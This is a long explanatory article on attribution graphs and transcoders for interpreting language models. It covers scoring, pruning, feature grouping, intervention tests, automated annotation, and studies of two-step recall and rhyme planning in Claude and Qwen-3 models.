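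A node's influence can also differ from the effect of removing the node. "Texas" has an influence of 0.625. If we set its activation to zero, its direct edge to the logit disappears and "say Austin" falls from 6 to 2, so the logit's total input falls by 75%, from 8 to 2. If "say Austin" had a threshold of 3, it would switch off and the total input would fall by 100%.

Influence is still a useful guide to a feature's effect. Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn on 20 prompts and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Influence predicted these changes best, followed by the weight of the feature's direct edge to the output, and then the feature's activation.

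### Replacement and completeness scores

The replacement and completeness scores have exact formulas in terms of influence. The replacement score is the tokens' share of the total influence on the output, which is 0.75 in the invented graph. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes it as the fraction of paths from tokens to logits that run entirely through features. The two descriptions agree only if each path is weighted by its strength.

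The completeness score considers one node at a time. For each node $t$ with inputs, let $\varepsilon_t$ be the share of its inputs that comes from errors and $I_t$ its influence on the output, with $I_t = 1$ for the logit itself if the graph has only one. The score is the weighted average

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_t I_t\,(1 - \varepsilon_t)}{\sum_t I_t}$$

In the example, errors contribute nothing directly to the logit, 12.5% of the input to "say Austin" and 25% of the input to "Texas":

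$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.875 + 0.625 \times 0.75}{1 + 0.75 + 0.625} \approx 0.89$$

Completeness is more lenient because it gives partial credit. If most of the input to "say Austin" comes from features, that input counts toward the score even if everything further back comes from errors.

Neither score measures whether anyone can understand the features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* also builds graphs from neurons and notes that a graph with all the MLP neurons has a replacement score of 1. Such a graph has no errors because nothing has been replaced, but it is no easier to read than the original model.

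More active features can also raise the replacement score by providing more paths. In Zhuo and colleagues' comparison, JumpReLU had the worst reconstruction but the second-best replacement score, which they attribute to it having the most active features per token. The scores are therefore most useful for comparing transcoders with a similar L0.

### Path length

Shorter paths are easier to understand because they have fewer steps to interpret. To measure their length, Ameisen and colleagues add up the influence of the tokens along paths with at most $\ell$ edges, for each value of $\ell$, and divide by the tokens' total influence. In the invented graph, the tokens have an influence of 0.469 through paths with two edges and 0.281 through paths with three. The average length, weighted by influence, is

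$$\frac{2 \times 0.469 + 3 \times 0.281}{0.75} \approx 2.4$$

Suppose we use per-layer transcoders, which need two "Texas" features in successive layers. The first receives the same inputs as before, and the second receives 80% of its input from the first and 20% from a new error. The second also takes over the old feature's outgoing edges. The average length rises from 2.4 to 2.9. Completeness barely changes, from 0.89 to 0.88, but the replacement score falls from 0.75 to 0.66 because some of the influence that used to reach "Dallas" now ends at the new error.

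Ameisen and colleagues' results for 18L show a similar pattern. On one prompt, the average path had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a CLT. On another, using a CLT raised the replacement score from 0.37 to 0.61, but the completeness scores were almost equal. Single prompts are weak evidence, but the averages over the 260 passages in their evaluation set also favoured CLTs. Switching from per-layer transcoders to a CLT improved the scores more than any other change of method, and adding features gave large but diminishing returns. Shorter paths were one of the CLT's main advantages, though they may skip steps that the original model takes.

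### Pruning the graph

Even a short prompt produces a graph too large to read, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the least influential nodes and then the least influential edges.

They rank the nodes by influence and keep the highest until these account for 80% of the total influence. In the invented graph, the six influences sum to 2.375. "Say Austin", "Texas" and "Dallas" account for 78% of this, and adding "capital" brings the share to 89%. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* keeps the smallest set that reaches the threshold, so it would keep all four. Ameisen and colleagues' pseudocode stops just before the threshold, so it would drop "capital". The choice makes little difference in a graph with thousands of nodes.

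The sum behind the 80% counts the same influence several times, so the 80% is not the share of the answer that the remaining nodes explain. For example, the path from "Dallas" through "Texas" and "say Austin" adds to the influence of all three nodes. Ameisen and colleagues say one can interpret the thresholds as shares of the influence on the output only "very roughly speaking".

For the edges, they recalculate the shares in the smaller graph and give each edge a score, which is its share of the target's inputs multiplied by the target's influence. They keep the highest-scoring edges until these account for 98% of the total. With "capital" included and both errors removed, the edges score as follows:

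| Edge | Score | Cumulative share |
|---|---|---|
| "say Austin" to logit | 0.75 | 31% |
| "Dallas" to "Texas" | 0.68 | 59% |
| "Texas" to "say Austin" | 0.43 | 76% |
| "capital" to "say Austin" | 0.32 | 90% |
| "Texas" to logit | 0.25 | 100% |

At 98%, all five edges remain. At 85%, the direct edge from "Texas" to the logit would go.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* uses a simpler rule that removes every edge whose weight is below a fixed threshold, regardless of whether the edge's target affects the answer. If "Dallas" strongly activated a feature for sports teams that had no effect on the answer, this rule would keep the edge between them, while pruning by influence would remove it.

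When Ameisen and colleagues score a pruned graph, they count the removed nodes as errors, so pruning can't improve the scores by removing error nodes. Removing the two error nodes from the invented graph leaves its replacement score at 0.75. Removing "capital" as well lowers the replacement score to 0.47 and the completeness score from 0.89 to 0.78.

With the default thresholds, pruning typically reduces the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold, though this depends on the length of the prompt. Completeness falls by about 20%. Ameisen and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand and call the choice arbitrary. For one prompt, in which the model had to complete an acronym, they report the effect of several node thresholds:

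| Node threshold | Completeness score | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 236 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 137 |
| 0.8 (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 27 |

Removing the first nodes reduces completeness very little. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.9 removes 99 nodes and reduces completeness by 0.04, while lowering it from 0.8 to 0.7 removes only 28 nodes and reduces completeness by 0.12, about ten times as much per node.

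The graph for this acronym is unusually small. Ameisen and colleagues report that even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, too many to interpret all at once. Their published diagrams show only selected parts of these graphs and often omit necessary but uninteresting features, such as one that is active when the prompt is a maths problem. The team deliberately doesn't score these diagrams, so a high score for a graph doesn't show that its published diagram is equally complete.

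## Reading a graph and testing it by intervention

A pruned attribution graph is a network of numbered features that researchers still have to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues label the features, group those with similar roles, and change them in the original model to test the explanation. They demonstrate this with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the small research model 18L completes with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model probably hasn't memorised its acronym. Its vocabulary has a separate token for marking capitals and a single token for "dag", so the model must combine the initials of three words in one prediction.

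### Labelling the features

Researchers label a feature mainly by reading texts that activate it. Ameisen and colleagues read the texts with the strongest activations and a range of weaker ones. They also check which tokens the feature directly promotes and suppresses, and this check is more informative in later layers.

Two kinds of feature are fairly easy to label. Input features, common in early layers, activate on a particular word or a few closely related words. In the acronym graph, for example, several features activate on "Digital". Output features, common in late layers, promote particular next tokens. "Say DAG" promotes "DAG", and "say _A" promotes tokens with A as their second letter. Features in the middle layers are more abstract, and the researchers often need to look at their connections as well to label them.

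A feature's label can be wrong even when it looks obvious. In a study of addition, Ameisen and colleagues could check each feature against every pair of two-digit numbers. They found that they had mislabeled one feature as representing sums that end in 5, because of the text that followed where it was active, when it actually represented adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Features for ordinary language can't be checked this completely, so similar mistakes there are probably common and harder to notice. Still, the researchers report that imperfect labels were enough to find a lot of structure in the graphs.

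### Grouping features into supernodes

Three features are active on "Digital" in the acronym prompt. They respond to the word in different contexts and capitalisations, but only its initial D matters here, and all three have positive edges to the same later features. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat them as one supernode.

How the researchers group features into supernodes depends on the prompt and on what they want to show. They may group features that are active in similar contexts, promote similar tokens or have similar edges. They generally want the features in a supernode to promote one another and to affect later nodes in the same direction. They sometimes include a polysemantic feature if one of its meanings fits. For example, one feature in their "Michael Jordan" supernode is more active on the word "synergy" than on his name. They tried to automate the grouping by clustering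 decoder vectors or edges, but no method produced all the groups they needed.

To draw an edge from supernode $s$ to supernode $t$, they average over the features in $t$:

$$E_{s \to t} = \frac{\sum_{i \in t} f_i \sum_{j \in s} A_{ij}}{\sum_{i \in t} f_i}$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the share of feature $i$'s input that comes from feature $j$, and $f_i$ is the share that comes from outside feature $i$'s own supernode. Suppose "say D_" had two features. The first gets 60% of its input from "Digital" and the rest from other supernodes, so its $f$ is 1. The second gets 80% from the first feature, 10% from "Digital" and 10% from elsewhere, so its $f$ is 0.2. The edge from "Digital" to "say D_" is (1 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1) / 1.2, or about 0.52. A simple average would give 0.35 because it would weight both features equally, even though the second mostly repeats the first.

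The finished diagram has three main paths, one for each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each word's features promote features for its initial in the right position in the acronym. These promote "say DAG" and the answer, partly through intermediate groups such as "say DA_". Features that respond to being inside an acronym that begins with N also promote the answer. "National" has hardly any influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the attention heads attend, an effect the graph leaves out.

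### Why changing a cross-layer feature is difficult

If this explanation is right, suppressing the "Digital" features in the original model should weaken the features for an initial D and make "DAG" less likely. A cross-layer feature writes to many MLP outputs, and changing what it writes at every layer as the model runs can count its effect twice.

Suppose the first MLP writes 2 to the residual stream, and the second writes half of whatever the first wrote, so 1. A cross-layer feature reproduces both outputs by writing 2 at the first layer and 1 at the second. To remove the feature, we first subtract 2 from the first MLP's output. The second MLP now reads 0, so it already writes 0. If we also subtract the feature's 1 there, the second output becomes −1, and the total falls from 3 to −1 instead of the intended 0. With more layers, the excess can become large.

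Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. They choose a range of layers and calculate, from the recorded values, what each MLP output in the range would be with the feature changed.
3. They hold the MLPs in the range at these values and let the later MLPs run normally. Attention patterns stay fixed throughout.

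In the example, both outputs become 0, as intended. The later MLPs are the original model's, so they respond to the change as they would in that model, apart from any change in attention.

The result of constrained patching depends on the chosen end layer. The "Analytics" features act on the answer mostly through the "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG" features, which are in layer 13 and beyond. These later features can respond if the patching range ends before layer 13, but if it extends past them, the MLPs that would produce the response are held fixed and much of the effect disappears. The researchers therefore expected the effect of suppressing "Analytics" to level off before layer 13 and then shrink.

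With iterative patching, they instead recalculate the features inside the range after each change, so a change to one feature can affect the next. They then put the resulting residual stream back into the model. This includes the indirect effects that constrained patching blocks. But the transcoder determines these effects within the range, and errors build up through repeated encoding and decoding. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for testing a graph because it changes less at once.

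### Suppressing each part of the acronym

For each supernode, Ameisen and colleagues set its features to the negative of their original activations and measured the effect on the other supernodes and the answer. Suppressing the features for a word weakened the features for its initial. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened "say DA_", as expected if that supernode depends on both letters.

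Suppressing "say _A" or "say DA_" at this strength had less effect, changing the answer's logit only slightly. The researchers attribute this partly to group size, since "say _A" has one feature while "say D_" has six. "Say _A" also acts on the answer indirectly, through "say DA_". Setting "say _A" to −5 times its original value did change the logit.

### Which results test the graph

Much of this agreement was almost guaranteed. In the invented Dallas graph from the previous section, "say Austin" has an input of 6, of which 4 comes from "Texas". Setting "Texas" to zero removes a known vector from the residual stream, and we measure the input to "say Austin" by taking the inner product of the stream with its known encoder vector. With attention fixed, that input has to fall by about 4, whatever mechanism the original model uses. Ameisen and colleagues describe direct edges as "nearly forced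 to be confirmed", and as certain to be confirmed if the patch ends at the target feature's own layer.

Indirect effects test a graph better than direct ones. If feature X promotes Y, and Y promotes Z, then suppressing X weakens Y more or less automatically, but Z weakens through Y only if the model's own MLPs respond to the change as the graph implies. In the acronym case, the weakening of the features for an initial A after suppressing "Analytics" is therefore poor evidence for the graph. The later effects on "say DAG" and the answer are better evidence, although part of the effect on the answer is also automatic, because each word's features have a direct edge to the logit.

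It also helps to check that intervening on one part of the graph has little effect on parts it has no path to. 18L completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", at 65% confidence. The graph shows one path from the words "plays" and "sport", which promotes sports in general, and another from "Michael Jordan", which promotes basketball. Ameisen and colleagues found that suppressing either the "sport" or the "Michael Jordan" supernode had a large effect on the answer but a comparatively small effect on the other supernode. This supports the view that the two paths run in parallel.

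### How hard to steer, and where

Ameisen and colleagues multiply a feature's activation by −1, which gives it a negative value that can't occur in normal use. They do this because setting features to zero often changes the model's answer too little. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism.

For example, suppose the features in a supernode carry 40% of a signal, and reconstruction errors and features outside the group carry the rest. Setting the supernode to zero removes 40% of the signal, setting it to −1 times its original value removes 80%, and setting it to −1.5 times that value removes all of it. On this account, a negative value makes up for features that the researchers missed. But it could also make an unimportant feature look important, so a result at −5 times the original value is weaker evidence than a result at zero. The same problem arises when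 researchers add a feature that wasn't active on the prompt, often setting it well above its normal range.

For each supernode in the acronym case, the researchers also tried several end layers and reported the one with the largest effect on the logit. This is reasonable for finding where a feature acts, but it makes the effects look larger than they would at a layer chosen in advance. Ameisen and colleagues call their validation "very coarse" because they usually change whole supernodes and check only the direction of the effect. In broader tests, predictions were reasonably good a few layers after the change but much worse many layers later.

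Random controls are useful here because a strong intervention can lower the model's confidence in the right answer for many reasons. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, suppressed features related to one answer and amplified features related to another, then compared the results with those from random sets that had the same number of features in each layer. In three of four domains, the random sets reduced the original answer more than the labelled ones did, but they rarely produced the intended new answer. A fall in the logit of "DAG" is therefore weak evidence by itself, and which other features weaken is more informative.

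### Features that are too specific

A feature labeled "say DAG" may be active in only some of the contexts where the model says "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues tested this kind of feature with twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature that was active on all twelve. The "say during" features also seemed to become less general as the cross-layer transcoder grew.

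Researchers call this feature splitting. It can lead to feature absorption, in which a general feature stops activating on cases that a more specific feature covers. For example, a feature might activate for all US cities except New York and Los Angeles, because those two have their own features. Smaller transcoders would split features less but would also reconstruct less of the model's computation.

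Supernodes partly solve the problem by regrouping the pieces, but someone has to do this by hand for every prompt. Different pieces may also be active on different prompts, which makes it hard to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism.

Feature splitting can even obscure the mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues describe graphs in which a model looks for a rhyme for "bent". Some of the active features are for words that end in "-nt", "-en" or "-es", and others are dedicated to the rhyme. The graph alone can't show whether the model combines several rough clues or the transcoder has split one rhyme feature into imperfect parts.

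### Features that are missing because something suppressed them

A graph can leave out an essential part of the explanation because inactive features have no nodes. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default when someone asks it a question. Features for familiar names and for questions with known answers suppress these default features. When someone asks about Michael Jordan, the graph shows what promotes "basketball" but has no node for "can't answer", so it doesn't show that the model would have declined to answer without this suppression.

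Ameisen and colleagues found this circuit by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. Nothing suppresses the "can't answer" features for Batkin, so they appear in his graph. The researchers could add them to Jordan's graph as inactive features and see what suppressed them. The circuit is important for understanding hallucination because explaining why a model made up an answer includes explaining why the "can't answer" features were inactive.

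The comparison worked because the researchers chose a pair of prompts that differed in the right way. Choosing such a pair requires some idea of what to look for, whereas a major attraction of attribution graphs is that researchers can explore them without a hypothesis. Ameisen and colleagues suggest instead removing active features one at a time to see which inactive features switch on. This would find features that a single other feature suppresses, but it could miss those that several features suppress together.

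### Circuit-tracer and Neuronpedia

Most researchers outside Anthropic do this work with *circuit-tracer*, which participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme originally released. Users can label features, group them into supernodes, and set them to new values in the model. Its tutorial runs on a free cloud GPU. The website Neuronpedia offers the same tool without installation, and users can steer Gemma 2 2B there directly. In their 2025 review, Lindsey and colleagues counted more than 7,000 graphs made on the site.

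Hanna and Mueller used transcoder circuits to study how Llama 3.2 1B handles fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file". This fragment can continue with ", he was arrested", which makes the file the thing the suspect changed, or with "was discarded", which makes the file the subject of a new clause. Lindsey and colleagues report that the model has features for the end of a clause and for the subject of a sentence, and that changing these features changes how the model continues the fragment.

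### Labelling groups with rules

Annotating a graph takes an experienced researcher one to two hours, so it is impractical to study thousands of prompts this way. Birardi and Paulo published a partly automated method called probe prompting in November 2025 and revised it in June 2026. They use a language model to write a few short variations on the original prompt, called probes, and apply fixed rules to how each feature responds.

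The probes help because a single prompt often leaves a feature's role ambiguous. In the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", one feature was most active on "is" and could have been a detector for that word. Across five probes it was also active on "the" and "as", but its strongest activations came just before "capital". The rules therefore label it "Say (capital)". Other rules identify features for a single word, a family of related words, or a relation that isn't tied to any one word. Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

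For this prompt, the method put 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes, with a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A human annotation on Neuronpedia scored 0.70 and 0.30. The difference is weak evidence about the quality of the groups, because the human annotator used only 21 features, and adding features tends to raise both scores.

A better test is to swap one answer for another. For a prompt about Fort Wayne, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the supernodes for Indiana and its capital and amplified those for Minnesota and its capital. The model's answer changed from "Indianapolis" to "St", the start of "St Paul". They also tested Texas as the target with each of the other 49 states as the source, using automatically labelled source groups. The intended change occurred for 40 states when the Texas groups were labelled automatically, for 38 when humans labelled them,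 and for none with random features.

The table shows how often the swap succeeded in all four domains.

| Question | Pairs | Labelled groups | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

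Steering the most influential features, chosen without regard to their labels, changed only 4.2% of the capitals. This is strong evidence that the labels identify features with the right content. But the criterion for success was lenient. For each pair, the researchers tried seven combinations of groups, searched over steering strengths, and counted a success if any setting worked, though they gave the controls a similar search. Amplifying features for the target capital also raises its logit almost directly, so a successful swap doesn't show that the model normally reaches the capital through the state.

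### Letting language models do the annotation

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) automates both grouping and labelling, but uses the MLP's own neurons instead of transcoder features. It measures how much each prompt token contributes to a neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributes to each likely next token. It then compares neurons on both measures and combines the two similarities with a harmonic mean (0.8 and 0.4 give 0.53), counting negative similarities as zero. If two neurons respond to the same tokens but have opposite effects on the answer, their combined similarity is zero, so the algorithm tends to put them in separate groups.

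A language model then describes each group, and a second model uses the description to predict the group's measured effects. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the measurements. On eight groups that humans had chosen for the Dallas question, the model's descriptions scored 0.77 for inputs and 0.81 for outputs, while an expert's scored 0.78 and 0.65. Each of the model's scores is the best of 20 attempts.

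Arora and colleagues also tested groups by steering, using a prompt that sometimes gets Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to recommend taking several pills at once. In 50 responses per setting, switching off a group that responds to the word "pills" raised the rate of harmful advice from 28% to 88%, which suggests that the group normally helps the model respond safely. Switching the group off also raised the share of incoherent responses from 5% to 21%, so some of the change may reflect general damage to the model.

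A simpler method groups features using only written descriptions of them. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) have GPT-5 mini describe each transcoder feature in Gemma 2 2B from five texts that activate it and the tokens it affects. The same model then uses these descriptions to sort the 50 most influential features into supernodes, assigns the remaining features in batches, and finally merges or removes groups. This costs about 5 cents for a graph with 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one with 585.

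They compared the results with 15 human-annotated graphs in two tests. In one, a language model reads a supernode's description and has to pick which of ten features belongs to that supernode. In the other, it has to find the five texts out of ten that activate the supernode's features. The table shows the results when the method grouped only the 100 most influential features.

| | Automatic | Human | Chance |
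|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the right feature | 83.1% | 66.6% | 10% |
| Picking the right texts | 82.1% | 81.8% | 50% |

The text test is fairer than the feature test. In the feature test, a model matches written descriptions, which favours the automatic groups because the method forms them by comparing written descriptions. On the text test, the automatic and human groups did about equally well.

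Patel and colleagues also ran the method on 100 questions about capitals, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. It produced a supernode for the intermediate step in 97 graphs. In two of the other three, it missed features that were present, and in the third, the pruned graph contained no such features. Suppressing the supernodes made the correct answer less likely, and doubling them made it more likely.

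However, the method ignores each feature's layer, prompt position and edges, all of which human annotators rely on. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to reveal the known structure.

When graphs take little effort to annotate, researchers can search many of them for unexpected behavior. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia and had a language model choose ten for human review, two of which they found interesting. In one, the model completes "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers are active even though the prompt doesn't mention water, and when the model continues, it writes "Fork of the Flathead River". This suggests that the model had represented the river before naming it, but the river features could also reflect that "North Fork" is a common name for a river.

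## Two-step recall, planning and written reasoning

In March 2025, Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, as a companion to *Circuit Tracing*. *On the Biology* uses attribution graphs to study ten kinds of behavior in Claude 3.5 Haiku, mostly with the 30-million-feature CLT. Three of the studies examine whether the model works through intermediate steps when it answers a question that requires two facts, writes a rhyming couplet, or solves maths problems in writing.

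### How often the graphs helped

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify precisely.

The researchers chose the published examples from their successful cases and call them a biased sample, because their tools reveal some mechanisms more easily than others. They say that even in these cases they found only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Each example therefore shows that a mechanism exists in at least one context, but not how common it is.

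A second kind of selection would be to publish only the cases where the interventions worked. To limit this, the researchers aimed to choose each case before running the interventions, and they fixed the labels and supernodes before measuring any effects. However, they didn't formally preregister their hypotheses.

The low success rate matters most when a graph shows nothing worrying. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous mechanism, and that a graph would reveal such a mechanism a quarter of the time. Finding nothing then lowers the probability only from 50% to about 43%. Lindsey and colleagues warn that if their current methods found no problems, that would be only modest evidence of safety.

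### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It was unclear whether the model works out the state first or recalls a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues grouped the features in the graph into supernodes. The "capital" supernode, for example, contains four features that are most active on the exact word "capital" and several broader ones, including one that responds to words for "capital" in Turkish, Hindi and Indonesian. The supernodes "say a capital" and "say Austin" contain output features.

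The graph has two main paths. In one, "Dallas" promotes "Texas", and in the other, "capital" promotes "say a capital". The paths meet at "say Austin", which promotes the answer, "Austin". "Texas" and "say a capital" also promote the answer directly.

Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed each supernode in the original model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "Texas". When they suppressed "say a capital", the model no longer answered with a capital. The model therefore seems to handle the place and the type of answer separately. The changes in its answers are better evidence for this than the drop in "Texas", which was almost certain to occur.

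In a more demanding test, they replaced Texas with somewhere else. They ran a matching prompt about Oakland, found the "California" features in its graph, and returned to the Dallas prompt. There they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California", and the model answered "Sacramento". They repeated this with features from other prompts:

| Features that replaced "Texas" | Answer |
|---|---|
| California | Sacramento |
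| Georgia | Atlanta |
| British Columbia | Victoria |
| China | Beijing |
| Byzantine Empire | Constantinople |

In the swaps that needed stronger steering, the new features didn't represent a US state. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such features fit less naturally into a circuit that normally handles states.

These swaps are good evidence for an intermediate step. The prompt still said "Dallas", so a model relying only on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin should not have answered "Sacramento". State features can promote their capitals directly, which may explain part of the effect. But the model named the capital each time, rather than another word associated with the new place, so it probably combined the new place with the rest of the question.

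The graph also contains the shortcut, in which "Dallas" features have positive connections to "Austin" features without going through "Texas". Lindsey and colleagues compare this to the coherent feedforward loop, a common pattern in biological systems in which one part affects another both directly and through an intermediate, and both routes push in the same direction. The swap did not remove the "Dallas" features, so the new state features had to outweigh whatever the shortcut contributed. The swap therefore shows that the two-step path can determine the answer when researchers steer it strongly, but not how much each path contributes in normal use.

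The simplified diagram leaves out parts of the graph that are harder to explain. One late feature is active when "Austin" is the likely next word, but it makes the model less likely to say "Austin". A similar feature exists for "rabbit" in the poem discussed below. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that these features regulate the model's confidence.

### Two-step recall beyond one question

The Dallas case is evidence that models can sometimes combine facts without writing down the steps, but it is a single success involving two very well-known facts, so it doesn't show that they can do so generally. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, note that earlier studies had found that models struggle with questions that require this and had produced mixed evidence about why. They add that if the difficulty reflected a fundamental limitation, many complex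 tasks would require written reasoning, which people could then monitor.

Researchers have found similar circuits in the much smaller Gemma 2 2B. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* cites the resemblance between the multi-step circuits it reports and Claude's as a sign that circuits can carry over between model families. Patel and colleagues' graphs for questions about capitals and Birardi and Paulo's swaps between US states provide similar evidence.

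These results cover short questions with a fixed form. In an earlier version of their work, *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), Birardi and Paulo reported only medium confidence in the method for short factual prompts on Gemma 2 2B, and low confidence for larger models and long written reasoning. It is also unclear how much of each answer comes through the intermediate step and how much through a shortcut.

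### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A model writing the second line of a couplet has to end on a word that rhymes and makes sense. It could improvise, looking for a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line, or it could choose the final word first and write a line that leads to it.

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When they traced the word "rabbit" back through the graph, they found that important features were active on the newline token between the two lines, before the model had written any of the second. They had expected the model to improvise the second line as it went.

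The path starts at "it", the last word of the first line. This word activates features for rhymes with its sound, which then activate features for the candidate words "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline. The candidate features promote "say rabbit" features at the end of the second line. Other features represent parts of the sound, such as the "ab" that "grab" and "rabbit" share.

The researchers tested where this plan takes effect by suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and adding a "green" feature from another poem, at one token position per run. The final word changed only when they intervened at the newline. This is a useful control because a feature that simply raised the probability of "green" wherever it was active should also have changed the final word when added closer to the end of the line.

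The planned word also affects the words that come before it. In the graph for "like" in the middle of the second line, the same "rabbit" features promote a group of features for comparisons. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote this part of the line differently, so that it led to "habit" instead. They also sampled 500 whole lines per experiment, and changing the plan changed the structure of the sentence.

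They then added the "rabbit" or "green" feature in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the new word in 70% of cases. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". One of the lines they show for "rabbit" ends in "hare", which suggests that the feature partly represents the animal as well as the word.

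"Green" doesn't rhyme with "light", so the added feature was strong enough to override the rhyme. Adding a word's feature at the newline can therefore shape the whole line, but the experiment doesn't show how often the model makes such plans itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may have written the others without planning ahead, or the CLT may have had no features for the planned words.

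### A stricter definition of planning

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* tests for planning in open models. The work isn't fully independent of Anthropic's, since Emmanuel Ameisen is one of its two authors, but the models, code and data are public. It starts from an objection to earlier studies, which treated a model as planning if researchers could predict its future words from its activations. A model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on doesn't need a plan, even though its output is easy to predict several numbers ahead.

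The paper therefore says that a model plans only if it has an internal representation of a future word or concept that meets two conditions:

1. **Forward planning.** Given an input of $n$ tokens, the representation causes the model to produce that word or concept at position $n + k$, where $k > 1$.
2. **Backward planning.** The representation also causes the model to write a context that makes the word or concept fit.

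Suppose a model writes "The capital of Texas is Austin" and already represents "Austin" when it reads "Texas". If removing that representation stops it from writing "Austin", the first condition holds. The second holds only if the representation also helped to produce "is", which is unlikely because the model can predict "is" without representing "Austin".

Hanna and Ameisen tested the Qwen-3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, using per-layer transcoders. They also tested the behavior of the 32-billion-parameter model, but didn't trace its circuits. In each of three simple tasks, the model has to choose a small grammatical word that depends on a word it hasn't written yet:

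| Choice | Example | Next word | Planned word | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a" or "an" | Someone who handles financial records is | an | accountant | 458 |
| "is" or "are" | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is | 1 | 360 |
| "el" or "la" | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es | el | pulpo | 411 |

The third example is Spanish for "The sea animal with eight tentacles is", and "pulpo" means octopus. In all three tasks, the planned word directly follows the grammatical one, the shortest distance the definition allows.

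Every model usually wrote "a" when it was correct, but this is not very informative because "a" is more common both in the dataset and in English. The two smallest models never wrote "an". Performance on "an" improved with size, but among the five models whose circuits were traced, only the 14B model got more than 80% of those cases right. For "is", the models with at least 8 billion parameters were always right, while the 4B model scored just below chance. The models did worse on the Spanish task, where none chose "la" correctly more than about 60% of the time.

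The smaller models could do the subtraction in the second task. Every model gave the right number when the researchers supplied the correct verb, and small models readily wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog". They could therefore find the number when they had to write it, but usually failed to use it one word earlier to choose the verb.

### Testing the planned word

In the 14B model's graph for the accountant example, features for accounting and "accountant" are active before the model writes the article. They promote "say an" features, which promote "an". Even the models that did badly had some features for the planned word, both for articles and for verbs.

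Hanna and Ameisen identified these planning features automatically and changed them in the original models. They set the features to zero where a model had succeeded and multiplied them by five where it had failed. Removing the features made the correct article less likely, and strengthening them made it much more likely, but almost only when the answer was "an". This fits the idea that the model produces "a" by default and needs an additional signal to produce "an". Strengthening randomly chosen features didn't help.

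Most of the planning features' useful effect seems to pass through other features, such as "say an". A simpler explanation would be that an "accountant" feature raises the probability of "an" directly, because the two often occur together. To test this, the researchers changed the planning features but froze all the others, which left only direct effects. Removing the planning features did much less harm than it had without the freezing, and strengthening them worsened performance as often as it improved it.

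A model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word, which would involve no planning. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "is 1 dog", where similar features affect the verb. That is reasonable for "is" and "are", but it leaves open whether the model handles some common noun phrases as single units.

The 4B and 8B models seem to have an unreliable version of the same mechanism. When they wrongly wrote "a", far fewer planning features were active than when they correctly wrote "an". The 14B model had many active in both cases, while the smallest models seldom had any. In Spanish, the researchers found few planning features, and these often represented the word in English. An English representation lacks the grammatical gender the task requires, which may help explain the poor results.

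### Qwen-3 mostly improvises its couplets

To test planning over a longer distance, Hanna and Ameisen had the models complete 985 couplets. The 14B model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time, or about 80% counting pairs that share only a vowel sound, such as "craze" and "page".

Its circuit suggests improvisation, which Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find in Claude. The model writes most of the second line with little sign of a planned ending. Near the end of the line, "near end of line" features become active and cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line. The heads move features for the rhyming sound from there, and these features promote a word that rhymes.

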